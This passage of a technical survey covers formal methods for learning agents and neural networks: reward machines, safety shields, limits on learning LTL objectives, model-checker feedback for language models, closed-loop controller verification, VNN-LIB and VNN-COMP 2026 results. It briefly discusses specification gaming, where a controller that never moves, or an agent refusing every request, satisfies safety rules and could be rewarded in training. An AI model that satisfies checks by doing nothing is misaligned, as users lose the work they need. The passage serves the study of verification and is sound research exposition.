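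Like a propositional formula, a reward that depends only on the current state cannot express the order of events. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a *reward machine*, a finite automaton that reads which atomic propositions are true at each step and outputs a reward. People can write one directly, or a program can translate a temporal formula into one.

In their main example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decoration. In LTL the task is

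`(¬broken) U (coffee ∧ ((¬broken) U office))`

The reward machine starts in the state "no coffee". Picking up coffee moves it to "has coffee", and reaching the office in that state ends the task with a reward of 1. Breaking a decoration in either state ends the task with no reward. At the office doorway, the robot should act differently depending on whether it has the coffee, so the policy needs both the robot's position and the machine's state as input. These pairs of position and state form the product of system and automaton that model checkers search.

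The robot earns nothing until it completes the whole task, so random attempts may teach it very little. Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore compute a value for each state of the machine and use the differences between these values as extra rewards. With a discount factor of 0.9, the rewards become:

| What happens | Original reward | Reward with the extra term |
|---|---|---|
| a step without coffee | 0 | 0.09 |
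| picking up coffee | 0 | 0 |
| a step while carrying coffee | 0 | 0.1 |
| delivering the coffee | 1 | 2 |
| breaking a decoration, without coffee | 0 | 0.9 |
| breaking a decoration, with coffee | 0 | 1 |

In the last two rows, the robot now receives a reward for breaking things, but the best policy stays the same because the extra terms raise the discounted total for every course of action by the same 0.9. For example, a robot that wanders around forever without coffee collects 0.09 at every step, which is also worth 0.9 in total after discounting. A reader could not tell from the list of rewards that the specification forbids breaking decorations.

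The machine also lets the agent learn more from each step. If the robot reaches the office without coffee, a program can compute the reward it would have received in the state "has coffee", and the agent can train on that case as well. In one test, a simulated running robot had to go back and forth between two points as often as possible in 1,000 steps. Trained with these additional cases, it completed nine laps on average, while a standard learning method without them was no better than random after 30 million steps.

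These methods don't guarantee that the agent will satisfy the formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that their method reaches an optimal policy if it keeps a table with a separate value for every combination of state and action, and tries each combination infinitely often. The proof doesn't cover finite training, or the neural networks that replace the table in larger problems. The robot may also have to break decorations during training to learn that doing so brings no reward.

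Even an optimal policy may violate the specification. Suppose a short route to the office carries a 5% risk of breaking a decoration, and a safe route takes one step longer. The extra step reduces the value of the reward by 10%, so the policy with the highest expected reward takes the risk. A large enough penalty for breaking decorations would reverse this choice, but the result would then depend on numbers that are not in the formula.

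Reward machines also have finitely many states, so they cannot express a reward that depends on an unlimited count, such as how often the agent has visited a place. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends them to pushdown machines, which have a stack as extra memory. AgentLTL (2026) also uses its tool-call formulas as a training reward.

### Blocking actions with a shield

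When even one violation is unacceptable, the agent must be prevented from committing it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a program called a *shield* between the agent and its surroundings. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. It works during and after training, and it doesn't need information about how the agent makes its choices.

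A monitor that blocks a forbidden action at the last moment is sometimes too late, and one of their examples shows why. A program controls the valve that fills a water tank:

- The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres.
- While the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second.
- Between 0 and 1 litre flows out every second.
- After opening or closing, the valve must stay as it is for at least three seconds.

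Suppose the level is 95 and the program opens the valve. This breaks no rule yet, but the valve must now stay open for three seconds. In that time up to 6 litres may flow in and possibly none will flow out, so the level may reach 101. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93. It also forbids closing the valve until the level has reached 4, because the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

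To find these limits, a program needs an automaton for the safety formula and a description of what the surroundings may do. It combines the two into a game between the agent and its surroundings. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the general form of this problem, in which the surroundings set some of the atomic propositions, the system sets the others, and the system must satisfy the formula whatever the surroundings do. For a safety formula, the calculation runs backwards:

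1. Start with all the game states in which the formula has not been violated.
2. Remove every state in which the surroundings can make a move that leaves the agent no action leading to a remaining state.
3. Repeat until there is nothing more to remove.

The shield allows exactly the actions that lead to one of the remaining states. For the water tank, the game had 602 states and the calculation took less than a second.

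To enforce the login rule on the shop's agent, the shield only has to block `read` until a login has occurred, which requires no planning. Suppose the shop also requires a notification within ten moments of every refund. If the description allows the mail service to fail any number of times, the shield would block every refund, because repeated failures could prevent the notification from being sent in time. If it limits failures to three attempts in a row, and each attempt takes one moment, the shield allows refunds and makes the agent start sending by the seventh moment after each one.

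Without a deadline, the notification rule is a liveness property, so the shield never reaches a moment when it must act. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses shields that also preserve liveness. It uses GR(1), a part of LTL for systems that must keep reaching their goals as long as their surroundings behave as assumed. Another restriction is that the safety formula is fixed in advance. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (2025) addresses this by allowing formulas with parameters.

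In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car learned to drive around a block. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. The car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training, but the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In the underwater game *Seaquest*, a shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and stopped it from surfacing too early without any rescued divers. The submarine never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without the shield.

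Shielding guarantees a safety property from the first step of training if the description includes everything the surroundings can do. Alshiekh and colleagues need only a list of possible events, not their probabilities. But if the real surroundings do something the description rules out, the agent counts as having won the game, and the shield allows every action from then on. In the shop, this would happen if the mail service failed four times in a row.

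The guarantee also applies only to the agent and the shield together. When the shield replaces an action, the training program can either punish the agent for its original choice or give it the reward for the replacement. Punishment gives the agent a reason to avoid unsafe actions, but doesn't ensure that it learns to avoid all of them. If the agent receives the replacement's reward, it has no reason to stop choosing unsafe actions, since the shield always replaces them with safe ones. Either way, the shield has to remain in place after training.

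### What an agent can't learn from finite experience

A shield requires someone to describe the agent's environment. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that, for most LTL formulas, an agent that instead learns its environment by trial and error cannot come with a guarantee.

They use a standard definition of successful learning, called *probably approximately correct*. The user chooses a margin ε and an error rate δ. The learning program must return, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of steps it needs may grow at most polynomially with the number of states and actions and with the required precision, and must not depend on the environment's unknown transition probabilities.

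The proof uses two environments that look the same for a long time. In the shop example, the agent has paid a refund and wants to satisfy `F notify`. It can contact the customer by email or text message. In one environment, each email has a small probability p of getting through, and each text message has probability p of permanently closing the session. In the other, email and text message swap roles. In both, if neither event occurs, nothing changes and the agent may try again.

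The best policy is to keep using the right channel, which succeeds with probability 1. Using only the wrong one succeeds with probability 0. Until the agent has seen a message get through or a session close, it has no evidence about which channel is which. After N attempts, the probability that it has seen neither is (1 − p)^N, and a guess is then wrong half the time. To keep the probability of an error below δ, the agent needs

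`½ (1 − p)^N ≤ δ`, which means `N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)`

For an error rate of 10%, the number of attempts is:

| Probability p | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million |

The agent doesn't know p, so it can never tell whether it has tried often enough. No fixed number of attempts works for every possible p.

The difficulty disappears if the formula concerns only the next ten moments. When p is one in a million, neither channel is likely to do anything in that time, so the wrong choice has almost no effect on whether the formula is satisfied. When p is large, the agent can soon detect the difference. Over an endless run, however, even a tiny probability eventually determines the outcome.

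Yang, Littman and Carbin show that a formula is learnable in their sense if and only if there is a number H such that the first H moments of any trace decide whether the trace satisfies the formula. "The session never closes" is a safety property, but it is not learnable. It fails on the same pair of environments, because the agent has to know which channel to avoid. The login rule is not learnable either, since a session can go on for any length of time without a login or a read. If the shop ended every session after 100 moments and judged its rules on those moments alone, all of them would become learnable.

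They also ran several published learning programs on a similar pair, lowering p from 0.1 to 0.001. At smaller values of p, the programs needed far more steps to learn a good policy, as the proof predicts.

The theorem is about guarantees for *every* environment, so it does not show that learning usually fails. In an environment where nothing important is rare, an agent may learn an LTL task quickly. But the user can't conclude this from the training record. The same paper lists four ways to get a weaker or more limited guarantee:

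- Use formulas with a fixed time limit.
- Let the program report how good its policy is known to be. In the worst case it reports that it knows nothing.
- Supply some knowledge of the surroundings, such as the smallest probability of any possible step. If p were at least 0.01 in the example, 161 attempts would be enough.
- Replace LTL with a similar language in which later events count for less.

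Shielding belongs with the third option, because the description gives the agent information it cannot learn with certainty. The discounted rewards of reward machines belong with the fourth. Discounting makes learning easier, but the policy with the highest reward is not always the one most likely to satisfy the formula, as the two routes to the office show.

### Ranking a language model's answers with a model checker

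Language models usually learn to give better answers from human comparisons. People see two answers to the same request and choose one, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers like the chosen one. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback*, replaced the human judges with a model checker. They worked with Llama2-7B, a small language model of the time, and with instructions for driving a car:

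1. The language model writes a list of steps for a task, such as turning right at a traffic light.
2. In a second request, it rewrites the steps using a fixed vocabulary of atomic propositions, such as "car from left", and four actions: stop, turn left, turn right and go straight.
3. A program converts the steps into an automaton that controls the car, with one state for each step.
4. The model checker NuSMV combines this controller with a description of the traffic situation and checks 15 specifications in temporal logic.
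5. For every two answers to the same task, the one that satisfies more specifications counts as the better answer.

Direct preference optimization, a standard training method, used about 3,000 of these comparisons to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other. The share of specifications satisfied rose from about 60% to about 90%, and it also rose for tasks that were not in the training data.

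The right turn shows what the model checker contributes. Before the additional training, the language model wrote a sensible-looking list: go forward on green, look for cars from the left, then check for pedestrians on the right, then turn. One specification was

`G(turn_right → ¬(car_left ∨ pedestrian_right))`

NuSMV found a run that violates it. While the car is checking for pedestrians, the light turns red and another car arrives from the left. The controller has already checked for cars, so it turns into the other car's path. Yang, Bhatt and colleagues argue that a person reading the list would be unlikely to notice this. After training, the language model combined the two checks in a single step, and the new controller satisfied all 15 specifications.

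Training does not guarantee that the next answer will meet the specifications. Satisfying 90% of 15 specifications still leaves one or two violations in an average controller. But the model checker can also test each new controller before anyone uses it and reject those that fail. An accepted controller then satisfies the specifications in every run of the traffic description, and training only has to reduce the number of rejections.

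Counting satisfied specifications is a crude way to rank answers, because a controller that breaks only the rule about pedestrians ranks above one that breaks two minor rules. A controller can also satisfy specifications by doing nothing. A car that always stops would satisfy all five rules that Yang, Bhatt and colleagues quote in full, just as an agent that refuses every request satisfies the limit rule. Unless other rules in the set require the car to complete its task, training could reward a controller that never moves.

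They also tested the controllers in a driving simulator, where the car broke each of the five quoted rules less often after training. On real roads, a camera and an image-recognition program would decide which atomic propositions are true. They found that one such program was about as accurate on real pictures as on simulated ones, and concluded that the controllers would keep the same degree of formal guarantee in reality. This doesn't follow, because equal accuracy means only that the program makes mistakes about equally often in both settings, and the controllers were verified on the assumption that it makes none. If the camera misses a car from the left, the controller turns right, as its verified automaton allows.

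## 2018 to 2026: temporal properties of a trained controller in its environment

Yang, Bhatt and colleagues could use an ordinary model checker because their controller was an automaton with a few states. When a trained network steers the car, positions, speeds and the network's internal values are real numbers, so there are infinitely many states and no program can check them one by one. Solvers such as Reluplex can handle real numbers, but Katz and colleagues checked only one recommendation at a time. From 2018, researchers combined the two approaches to check a network together with its surroundings over many steps. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the specifications for such systems as formulas over the states of a plant, the physical process that the network controls.

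A proof about single outputs does not settle what happens over a run, because each action changes the next input. Suppose a controller has to keep an object near the centre of a line. At each step it reads the position x and chooses a push a, and the next position is x + a. A sensible input-output constraint is that the controller always pushes towards the centre. Two controllers that satisfy it for every input are a = −x/2 and a = −2.5x:

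| Step | Position with a = −x/2 | Position with a = −2.5x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | −3.375 |

The second controller always pushes in the right direction, but it overshoots by more at each step. Here an engineer could add the constraint that the push never exceeds the distance from the centre. But in a realistic system, where speed builds up and actions have delayed effects, it is hard to know which constraints on single outputs would be enough.

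### From one step to several

Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues (2018), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, knew of no earlier method that gave guarantees for a neural network acting in a closed loop with its surroundings. Their agent is a ReLU network without memory, which chooses each action from the current state alone. One of their examples is a cart of 1 kilogram on a frictionless track. Every second, the network receives the cart's position p and velocity u and applies a force a between −1 and 1 newton. Unless the cart hits an end of the track, its next state is

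`p′ = p + u + a/2` and `u′ = u + a`

These equations are linear, like the sums inside the network, so one mixed-integer program can contain both. This allows bounded model checking with arithmetic added. To check whether the cart can reach an unwanted position in five steps, the program includes five copies of the network and five of the equations, and connects each copy to the next.

A network without memory cannot estimate a speed from two successive positions. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, therefore turn to recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers, the *hidden state*, from one step to the next. For runs of a fixed length, they convert the recurrent network into a larger network without memory and apply the existing methods. A temporal formula can either require a condition to hold after exactly k steps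 or be an *until* with a limit of k steps. Temporal operators can't be nested, so a formula cannot express "the cart reaches the platform within ten steps and then stays there for five".

The next papers covered non-deterministic environments, which may respond to the same action in several ways. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) checked agents without memory, using a version of CTL with time limits. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) extended this to agents with memory and added a sound procedure for some properties without a time limit.

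### Several agents with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, extended the approach to several agents at once and to every LTL formula. With a single agent, the system repeats this cycle:

```
observation:  o = view(x)
action:       (a, h′) = network(o, h)
transition:   x′ ∈ step(x, a)
```

The state x describes the surroundings, h is the agent's hidden state, and a dash marks values for the next step. An agent may observe only part of x. The last line uses ∈ instead of = because an action can have several possible results, for instance when the wind varies. The description contains no probabilities, and a formula must hold for every permitted starting state and every possible result.

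The atomic propositions are linear inequalities over x, such as `position ≤ 1` or `2·position + speed ≤ 5`. They cannot multiply two variables, so a rule about kinetic energy or straight-line distance needs an approximation. In one experiment, Hosseini and colleagues measure distance as the horizontal difference plus the vertical difference, which linear inequalities can express.

### How the ranges grow

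The faster of their two solving methods is bound propagation through time. It computes a range for each part of x and h, sends these ranges through the network and the transition, and repeats this for every step. The method is sound, but its errors accumulate. Take the controller a = −x/2, which a network can compute as ReLU(−x/2) − ReLU(x/2), and a starting position anywhere between −1 and 1:

| Value | Computed range | True range |
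|---|---|---|
| x at the start | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| first push | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| x after one step | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| second push | −0.75 to 0.75 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| x after two steps | −2.25 to 2.25 | −0.25 to 0.25 |

The calculation adds the ranges of x and a as if the controller might push an object at the far right further right, which it never does. The second step repeats the error on a range that is already too wide. After two steps the computed range is nine times as wide as the true one, and after ten steps about 59,000 times as wide.

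Memory has the same effect. Hosseini and colleagues describe a small recurrent network whose output is always 0, but the computed upper limit on it is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The method can therefore prove that the output is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three.

Their slower method is a mixed-integer program that keeps the equations instead of the ranges. In the example with the line, it contains `x1 = x0 + a0`, `x2 = x1 + a1` and the constraints for each ReLU, so a solver can derive that x2 is a quarter of x0. The answer is exact, but every step adds another set of ReLUs that the solver may have to split on. The software therefore tries the ranges first. If they give no answer, it uses them to reduce the number of splits.

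### With and without a time limit

A formula such as "the angle is small after each of the next ten steps" depends on a fixed number of steps. A program can always decide such a formula with the exact method. The number of variables grows linearly with the number of steps, but the solver's running time may grow exponentially.

No program can correctly decide in every case whether an agent in its environment satisfies a formula without a time limit. Hosseini and colleagues prove this using a recurrent network as the agent and an environment whose next state is always the agent's last action. Earlier researchers had shown that recurrent networks can imitate any computer program if their internal numbers may have unlimited digits. Deciding whether a value ever rises above a threshold can therefore amount to deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

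*Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021) had presented a similar theorem for agents without memory. Hosseini and colleagues reject its proof because it uses ReLUs to build a function with a sudden jump. ReLUs are continuous, and adding, multiplying or composing a finite number of continuous functions can't produce a jump. Their objection undermines the proof but doesn't show that the theorem is false.

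Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a controller running on one has finitely many states and an exhaustive search would eventually end. This is little help in practice, because sixteen 32-bit memory values already have 2^512 combinations.

### Three partial procedures

Since no sound procedure can settle every case, Hosseini and colleagues combine three that each settle some. For the two simplest kinds of formula, they can give these verdicts:

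| Procedure | `G φ` holds | `G φ` fails | `F φ` holds | `F φ` fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| following all runs for k steps | no | yes | yes | no |
| finding a repeating run | no | no | no | yes |
| finding an inductive invariant | yes | no | no | yes |

"Yes" means that the procedure can sometimes reach the verdict. The framework accepts every LTL formula, but the procedure may return "unknown".

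If an analysis follows all runs for k = 20 steps and every run reaches the target in that time, then `F target`, which has no time limit, also holds. If one run leaves the safe region at step 7, `G safe` fails. But if every run stays safe for all 20 steps, `G safe` is still unproven, because a run could leave the safe region at step 21.

The repeating-run search looks for a run that avoids the target and returns to exactly the same state and memory. Such a loop refutes `F target` ("the target is eventually reached"). The search needs the exact method, because two overlapping ranges don't prove that any actual state repeats. In a finite system, every LTL formula that fails has a counterexample with a loop, but a system with real-valued states may have none. For example, an object that starts at 1 and halves its position at every step never gets below 0, so "eventually below 0" fails, yet the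 object never returns to an earlier position.

**Finding an inductive invariant.** An *inductive invariant* is a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If φ is true throughout the set, `G φ` holds forever. Hosseini and colleagues search for such a set in two directions:

- They start from the initial states and keep adding the states that the system can reach next, until a step adds nothing new. In the example with the line, positions between −1 and 1 lead to positions between −0.5 and 0.5. These are already in the set, so a single step proves that the object always stays between −1 and 1. The computed range of −1.5 to 1.5 would not have proved it.
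- They start from all conceivable states, including ones the system never reaches, and apply steps until φ is true of everything that remains. If the line runs from −8 to 8, every object is between −2 and 2 after two steps. The program then only has to check the steps before that for the real starting states.

Both searches can fail even though an invariant exists. For the object that starts at 1, the positions from 0 to 1 form an invariant that proves x is never negative. The first search never stops, because each step adds a smaller position. The second never removes the negative positions, because halving a negative number leaves it negative.

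An invariant can also refute `F φ` by showing that φ never becomes true on any run. Searching for a repeating run is more useful when φ becomes true on some runs but not others.

### What the experiments settled

Hosseini and colleagues tested controllers with 10 to 64 recurrent units in four simulated tasks common in reinforcement learning research. They limited each check to 10,000 seconds.

In the first task, a cart has to balance a pole. The formula requires the cart to stay near the centre and the pole's angle never to exceed a limit, which ranged from π/40 (4.5 degrees) to π/10 (18 degrees). As printed, the formula limits the angle on one side only.

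| Recurrent units | Result |
|---|---|
| one layer of 16 | counterexamples for all four limits, in under 3 seconds each |
| two layers of 16 | proofs for all four limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each |
| one layer of 32 | a proof for π/40 in 41 seconds, two timeouts, and more than two hours for π/20 |

The second and third controllers have the same number of units, so size alone does not explain the difference. If the proof for π/40 is correct, the looser limits also hold, because an angle that never exceeds 4.5 degrees never exceeds 18 degrees. The solver's running time is evidently a poor guide to how hard a question is.

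The second task was to swing a pendulum upright. The formula was `F upright`, and the search covered at most 20 steps. Runs with 10 units ended within minutes, and runs with 20 units took between 36 minutes and almost two hours. With two layers of 10 units, one run ended after 2.4 hours and the other three timed out. Akintunde and colleagues' 2018 description of the same task uses steps of a twentieth of a second, so 20 steps would cover one second of movement.

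The third task compared three generations of the method on a simulated moon lander in wind, whose controller has two layers of 32 units. The formula required the lander's tilt to be below a limit after a given number of steps. These are the times in seconds for the limit π/30:

| Steps | 2019 method | 2023 method | 2025 method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
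| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 8 | timeout | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Hosseini and colleagues describe the gain over the 2023 method as about tenfold for larger numbers of steps. Their figures show a smaller gain, between 3.5 and 4 times at ten steps and less than 2 times at eight steps. The largest gains come in the first few steps, where the ranges alone are enough. All of the cart and pendulum results needed more than the ranges.

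In the last task, two or four agents had to cover landmarks without colliding. One formula requires the first agent to reach a landmark within t steps and then stay at landmarks for t steps. The other requires that, at every step up to t, the same agent will be at a landmark at some point in the next t steps. Running times grew almost exponentially with t, which went up to 9.

According to the paper, the first formula holds and the second fails. This is impossible for the formulas as printed, because an agent that satisfies the first is at a landmark at moment t, and every period the second covers includes t. The labels are probably swapped, in which case the agent keeps returning to landmarks but does not stay at them.

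### Repair, estimates and learned proofs

A failed check means that a controller is unsafe, or that it may be safe but has not been proved so. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use the failed check to change the controller. Their controllers divide the possible states into finitely many boxes and choose one action for each, so checking them does not require computing ranges for a network's internal values.

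The program computes which states the system can reach after each step. If an unsafe state is among them, it looks for a different action at the step before. That step may be too late, as when a car is already going too fast to brake before an obstacle, so the program goes back further until it finds an action that avoids the danger. It then changes the controller only in the boxes concerned, whereas retraining could introduce new faults anywhere. If the set of reachable states stops growing, it is an inductive invariant, and the repaired controller is safe without a time limit. Kresse and colleagues report successful repairs in three simulated tasks, but the program can return "unknown".

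Some researchers only estimate how often agents violate a property. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports mean violation rates of about 1.2% and 1.7% for cooperating agents in a smaller and a larger version of one environment. A rival method that covers all possible behaviour did not finish within 45 minutes on a 16-by-16 grid in a navigation task. Other researchers look for shapes that fit the reachable states more closely than boxes do, such as the hybrid zonotopes in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026).

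Invariants and similar certificates are hard to find but easier to check. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) therefore trains a neural network on sampled behaviour to act as the certificate, then uses an SMT solver to check that the network meets the conditions of the proof everywhere. The training does not have to be reliable, because a badly trained certificate fails the check. But the solver needs a full description of the system.

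### The environment as written down

All the proofs here depend on such a description. Suppose wind can move the object on the line by up to 0.5 at each step, after the controller has halved its distance from the centre. An object that starts between −1 and 1 is then at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the centre after each step, so it provably stays between −1 and 1 forever. A real gust of 0.6 could push an object at 1 out to 1.1. The proof would still be valid, but it wouldn't apply because it assumes that gusts never exceed 0.5. An engineer who allows for gusts of 0.6 can prove only that the object stays within 1.2 of the centre.

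Mistakes in a description can be harder to notice than a missing gust. Hosseini and colleagues replace the trigonometric functions in the movements of the cart and the pendulum with straight pieces so that the solver can handle them. They note that such approximations can be as precise as one likes, but the proof is about the approximation unless the description also allows for the remaining error, for example by letting each action lead to a small range of next states. Kresse and colleagues require their calculation to include every path the real system could take. They also check the states between two decisions of the controller, because an object can hit an obstacle and be past it by the next step.

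Most of the equations for a cart or a lander come from physics, and engineers can measure how inaccurate they are. The shop agent's environment includes customers, a mail service and the text of every message it receives, and nobody has equations for those.

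## 2020 to 2026: a common query language and a yearly contest

Most of the properties proved in the last few sections can be written as inequalities over a network's inputs and outputs. In 2020 researchers started a yearly contest for programs that prove such properties, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Since its second edition, the contest has used one file format for its queries, VNN-LIB, so every program gets the same ones.

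### One query, line by line

Suppose the shop's scoring network takes three numbers: the refund amount, the share of past orders the customer returned, and 0 for a man or 1 for a woman. Its outputs are the scores for "approve" and "refuse". With a limit of 500 and refunds of at most 10,000, the limit rule looks like this in VNN-LIB 1.0:

```
(assert (and (>= X0 500.01) (<= X0 10000.0)))
(assert (and (>= X1 0.0) (<= X1 1.0)))
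(assert (and (>= X2 0.0) (<= X2 1.0)))
(assert (>= Y0 Y1))
```

X names are inputs and Y names are outputs, both numbered from 0, and each operator comes before the values it compares. The first line restricts the query to amounts over the limit. The next two lines let the other inputs take any value between 0 and 1, including X2 = 0.5, which no customer has. A proof would therefore cover every customer, but a counterexample might not match any of them.

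The last line states the opposite of the rule because a VNN-LIB file describes a violation. It requires the "approve" score to be at least as high as the "refuse" score. A solver searches for an input that satisfies all four lines. It returns "sat" and the counterexample if it finds one, or "unsat" if it shows that none exists, which proves the property. An engineer who wrote the rule itself in the last line, as `(>= Y1 Y0)`, would probably get "sat" and learn only that the network doesn't favour approval for at least one large refund.

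The network is stored in a separate file in ONNX, a common format for trained networks. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, explain that this lets a solver check the file a company runs, not a translation of it. The bounds must therefore use the numbers the network receives. If the shop's software first divides every amount by 10,000, the lower bound must be 0.050001. Daggitt and colleagues wrote a compiler that accepts rules in the original units and converts them to the network's units by solving equations.

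### What version 2.0 adds

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and solver developers implemented incompatible variants of it. It had no number types and assumed a single network with one input and one output. It also had no mathematical definition of what a query means, so nobody could prove that a solver answered queries correctly.

Some people who set the contest's questions got around these limits by changing the networks. One group wanted to check predictions for a power grid against physical laws that involve sines and cosines. VNN-LIB supported neither, so they added layers to the network to do the calculation. Another group needed a condition that compares outputs with inputs, so they made the network output its inputs as well.

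Version 2.0, from May 2026, defines a formal grammar, rules for number types and the meaning of every query. Its designers wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for machine-checked proofs, to check that its parts fit together. A query can now cover several networks, several inputs and outputs, and values inside a network.

ONNX has no formal definition of what a network file computes, so Roy and colleagues define the meaning of a query relative to a definition that someone else must supply. A working group has been preparing such a definition for part of ONNX since 2024 but has not announced a release date.

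### Properties of two runs

One answer is enough to break the limit rule. But no single answer can show that the network treats men and women differently, since a refusal is only suspicious next to an approval for someone in the same position. A query for this needs two copies of the network:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [3])
  (declare-output B real [2]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
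  (declare-input C real [3])
  (declare-output D real [2]))

(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (== A[2] 0.0))
(assert (== C[2] 1.0))
(assert (>= B[0] B[1]))
(assert (< D[0] D[1]))
```

(A full file also needs a version number and the ranges for the amount and the returns.) The line `equal-to f` declares g to be the same network as f. The first four assertions describe a man and a woman with the same amount and the same share of returns. In the last two, the network approves his refund and refuses hers. If the answer is "unsat", no woman is refused a refund that a man with the same amount and share of returns would get. A second query, with the decisions swapped, checks the reverse. Neither query detects indirect effects. If women return more orders, a network that penalises returns can satisfy the rule and still refuse more women.

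Before version 2.0, users merged both copies into a single ONNX file. Daggitt and colleagues object that the merged file is not the one the company deploys, and that merging stops a solver from reusing results from one copy when it analyses the other.

The same construction can express monotonicity, for example that a larger amount never raises the "approve" score. The `isomorphic-to` declaration is for two networks with the same structure but different parameters. The shop can use it to check whether a retrained network makes the same decisions as the old one in a given region.

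### The 2026 contest

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in VNN-COMP 2026. The organisers ran them on cloud machines that cost the same to rent. Ten of the tools used a machine with 32 virtual processors and one 24-gigabyte graphics card. The main track had 3,373 questions in 24 sets. Each question had its own time limit, often about 100 seconds.

A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and no answer scored 0. A guess therefore raises a tool's expected score if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they penalise a false "unsat" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, reports "unsat" after sampling inputs and searching for extreme outputs, and its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. The organisers penalised only two of its answers.

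These are the results for the four leading tools and for SuperSimple, an intentionally basic tool that tries a quick search for counterexamples and then bound propagation without any splitting:

| Tool | Questions solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 93.8% | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 92.1% | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 79.4% | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
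| NeuralSAT | 78.2% | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 46.0% | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. Anyone can test a counterexample by running the network on it, but an "unsat" verdict is only as reliable as the tool's code, whether a person or an AI wrote it. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues propose requiring tools to output a proof with each "unsat".

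The share of questions solved varies a lot between sets. These are some of α,β-CROWN's results:

| Set | Parameters per network | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aircraft recommendations (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| pictures in 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
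| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGGNet16 (pictures) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The aircraft set shows the progress since 2017, when Reluplex took about 110 hours to complete 41 proofs of one property. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions in the set within a limit of 116 seconds per question, though on faster hardware.

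The overall percentages are hard to interpret. Almost a third of the questions come from the tiny sentence classifiers, which raises the average, but several proposers removed questions that basic methods could settle. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed seven of the 24 sets.

One participant ran a larger test with α,β-CROWN, which gives a better idea of what a user can expect. It covered 60,000 local robustness questions about six image classifiers, all trained to make robustness easier to prove, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question. The tool gave no answer to 5% of the questions overall, and to 14% for the worst network. One of the six classified 83.5% of its test images correctly. For 66.0% of the images, its answer was correct and provably stayed the same under any change of up to 2/255 in each colour value.

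Two sets used the new declarations on aircraft networks. Judging by their names, one concerned monotonicity and the other concerned pairs of networks with the same structure, but the organisers had not yet received a description of either. Four tools found counterexamples to all 50 questions in the monotonicity set, so it tested only the tools' ability to find counterexamples. In the other set, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and refuted four.

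A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the small vision transformers, while no other tool managed more than 123. This result needs particular caution because the people who proposed the set filtered out most questions with counterexamples, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound tools. ACT also received ten penalties on other sets.

### Which counterexamples count

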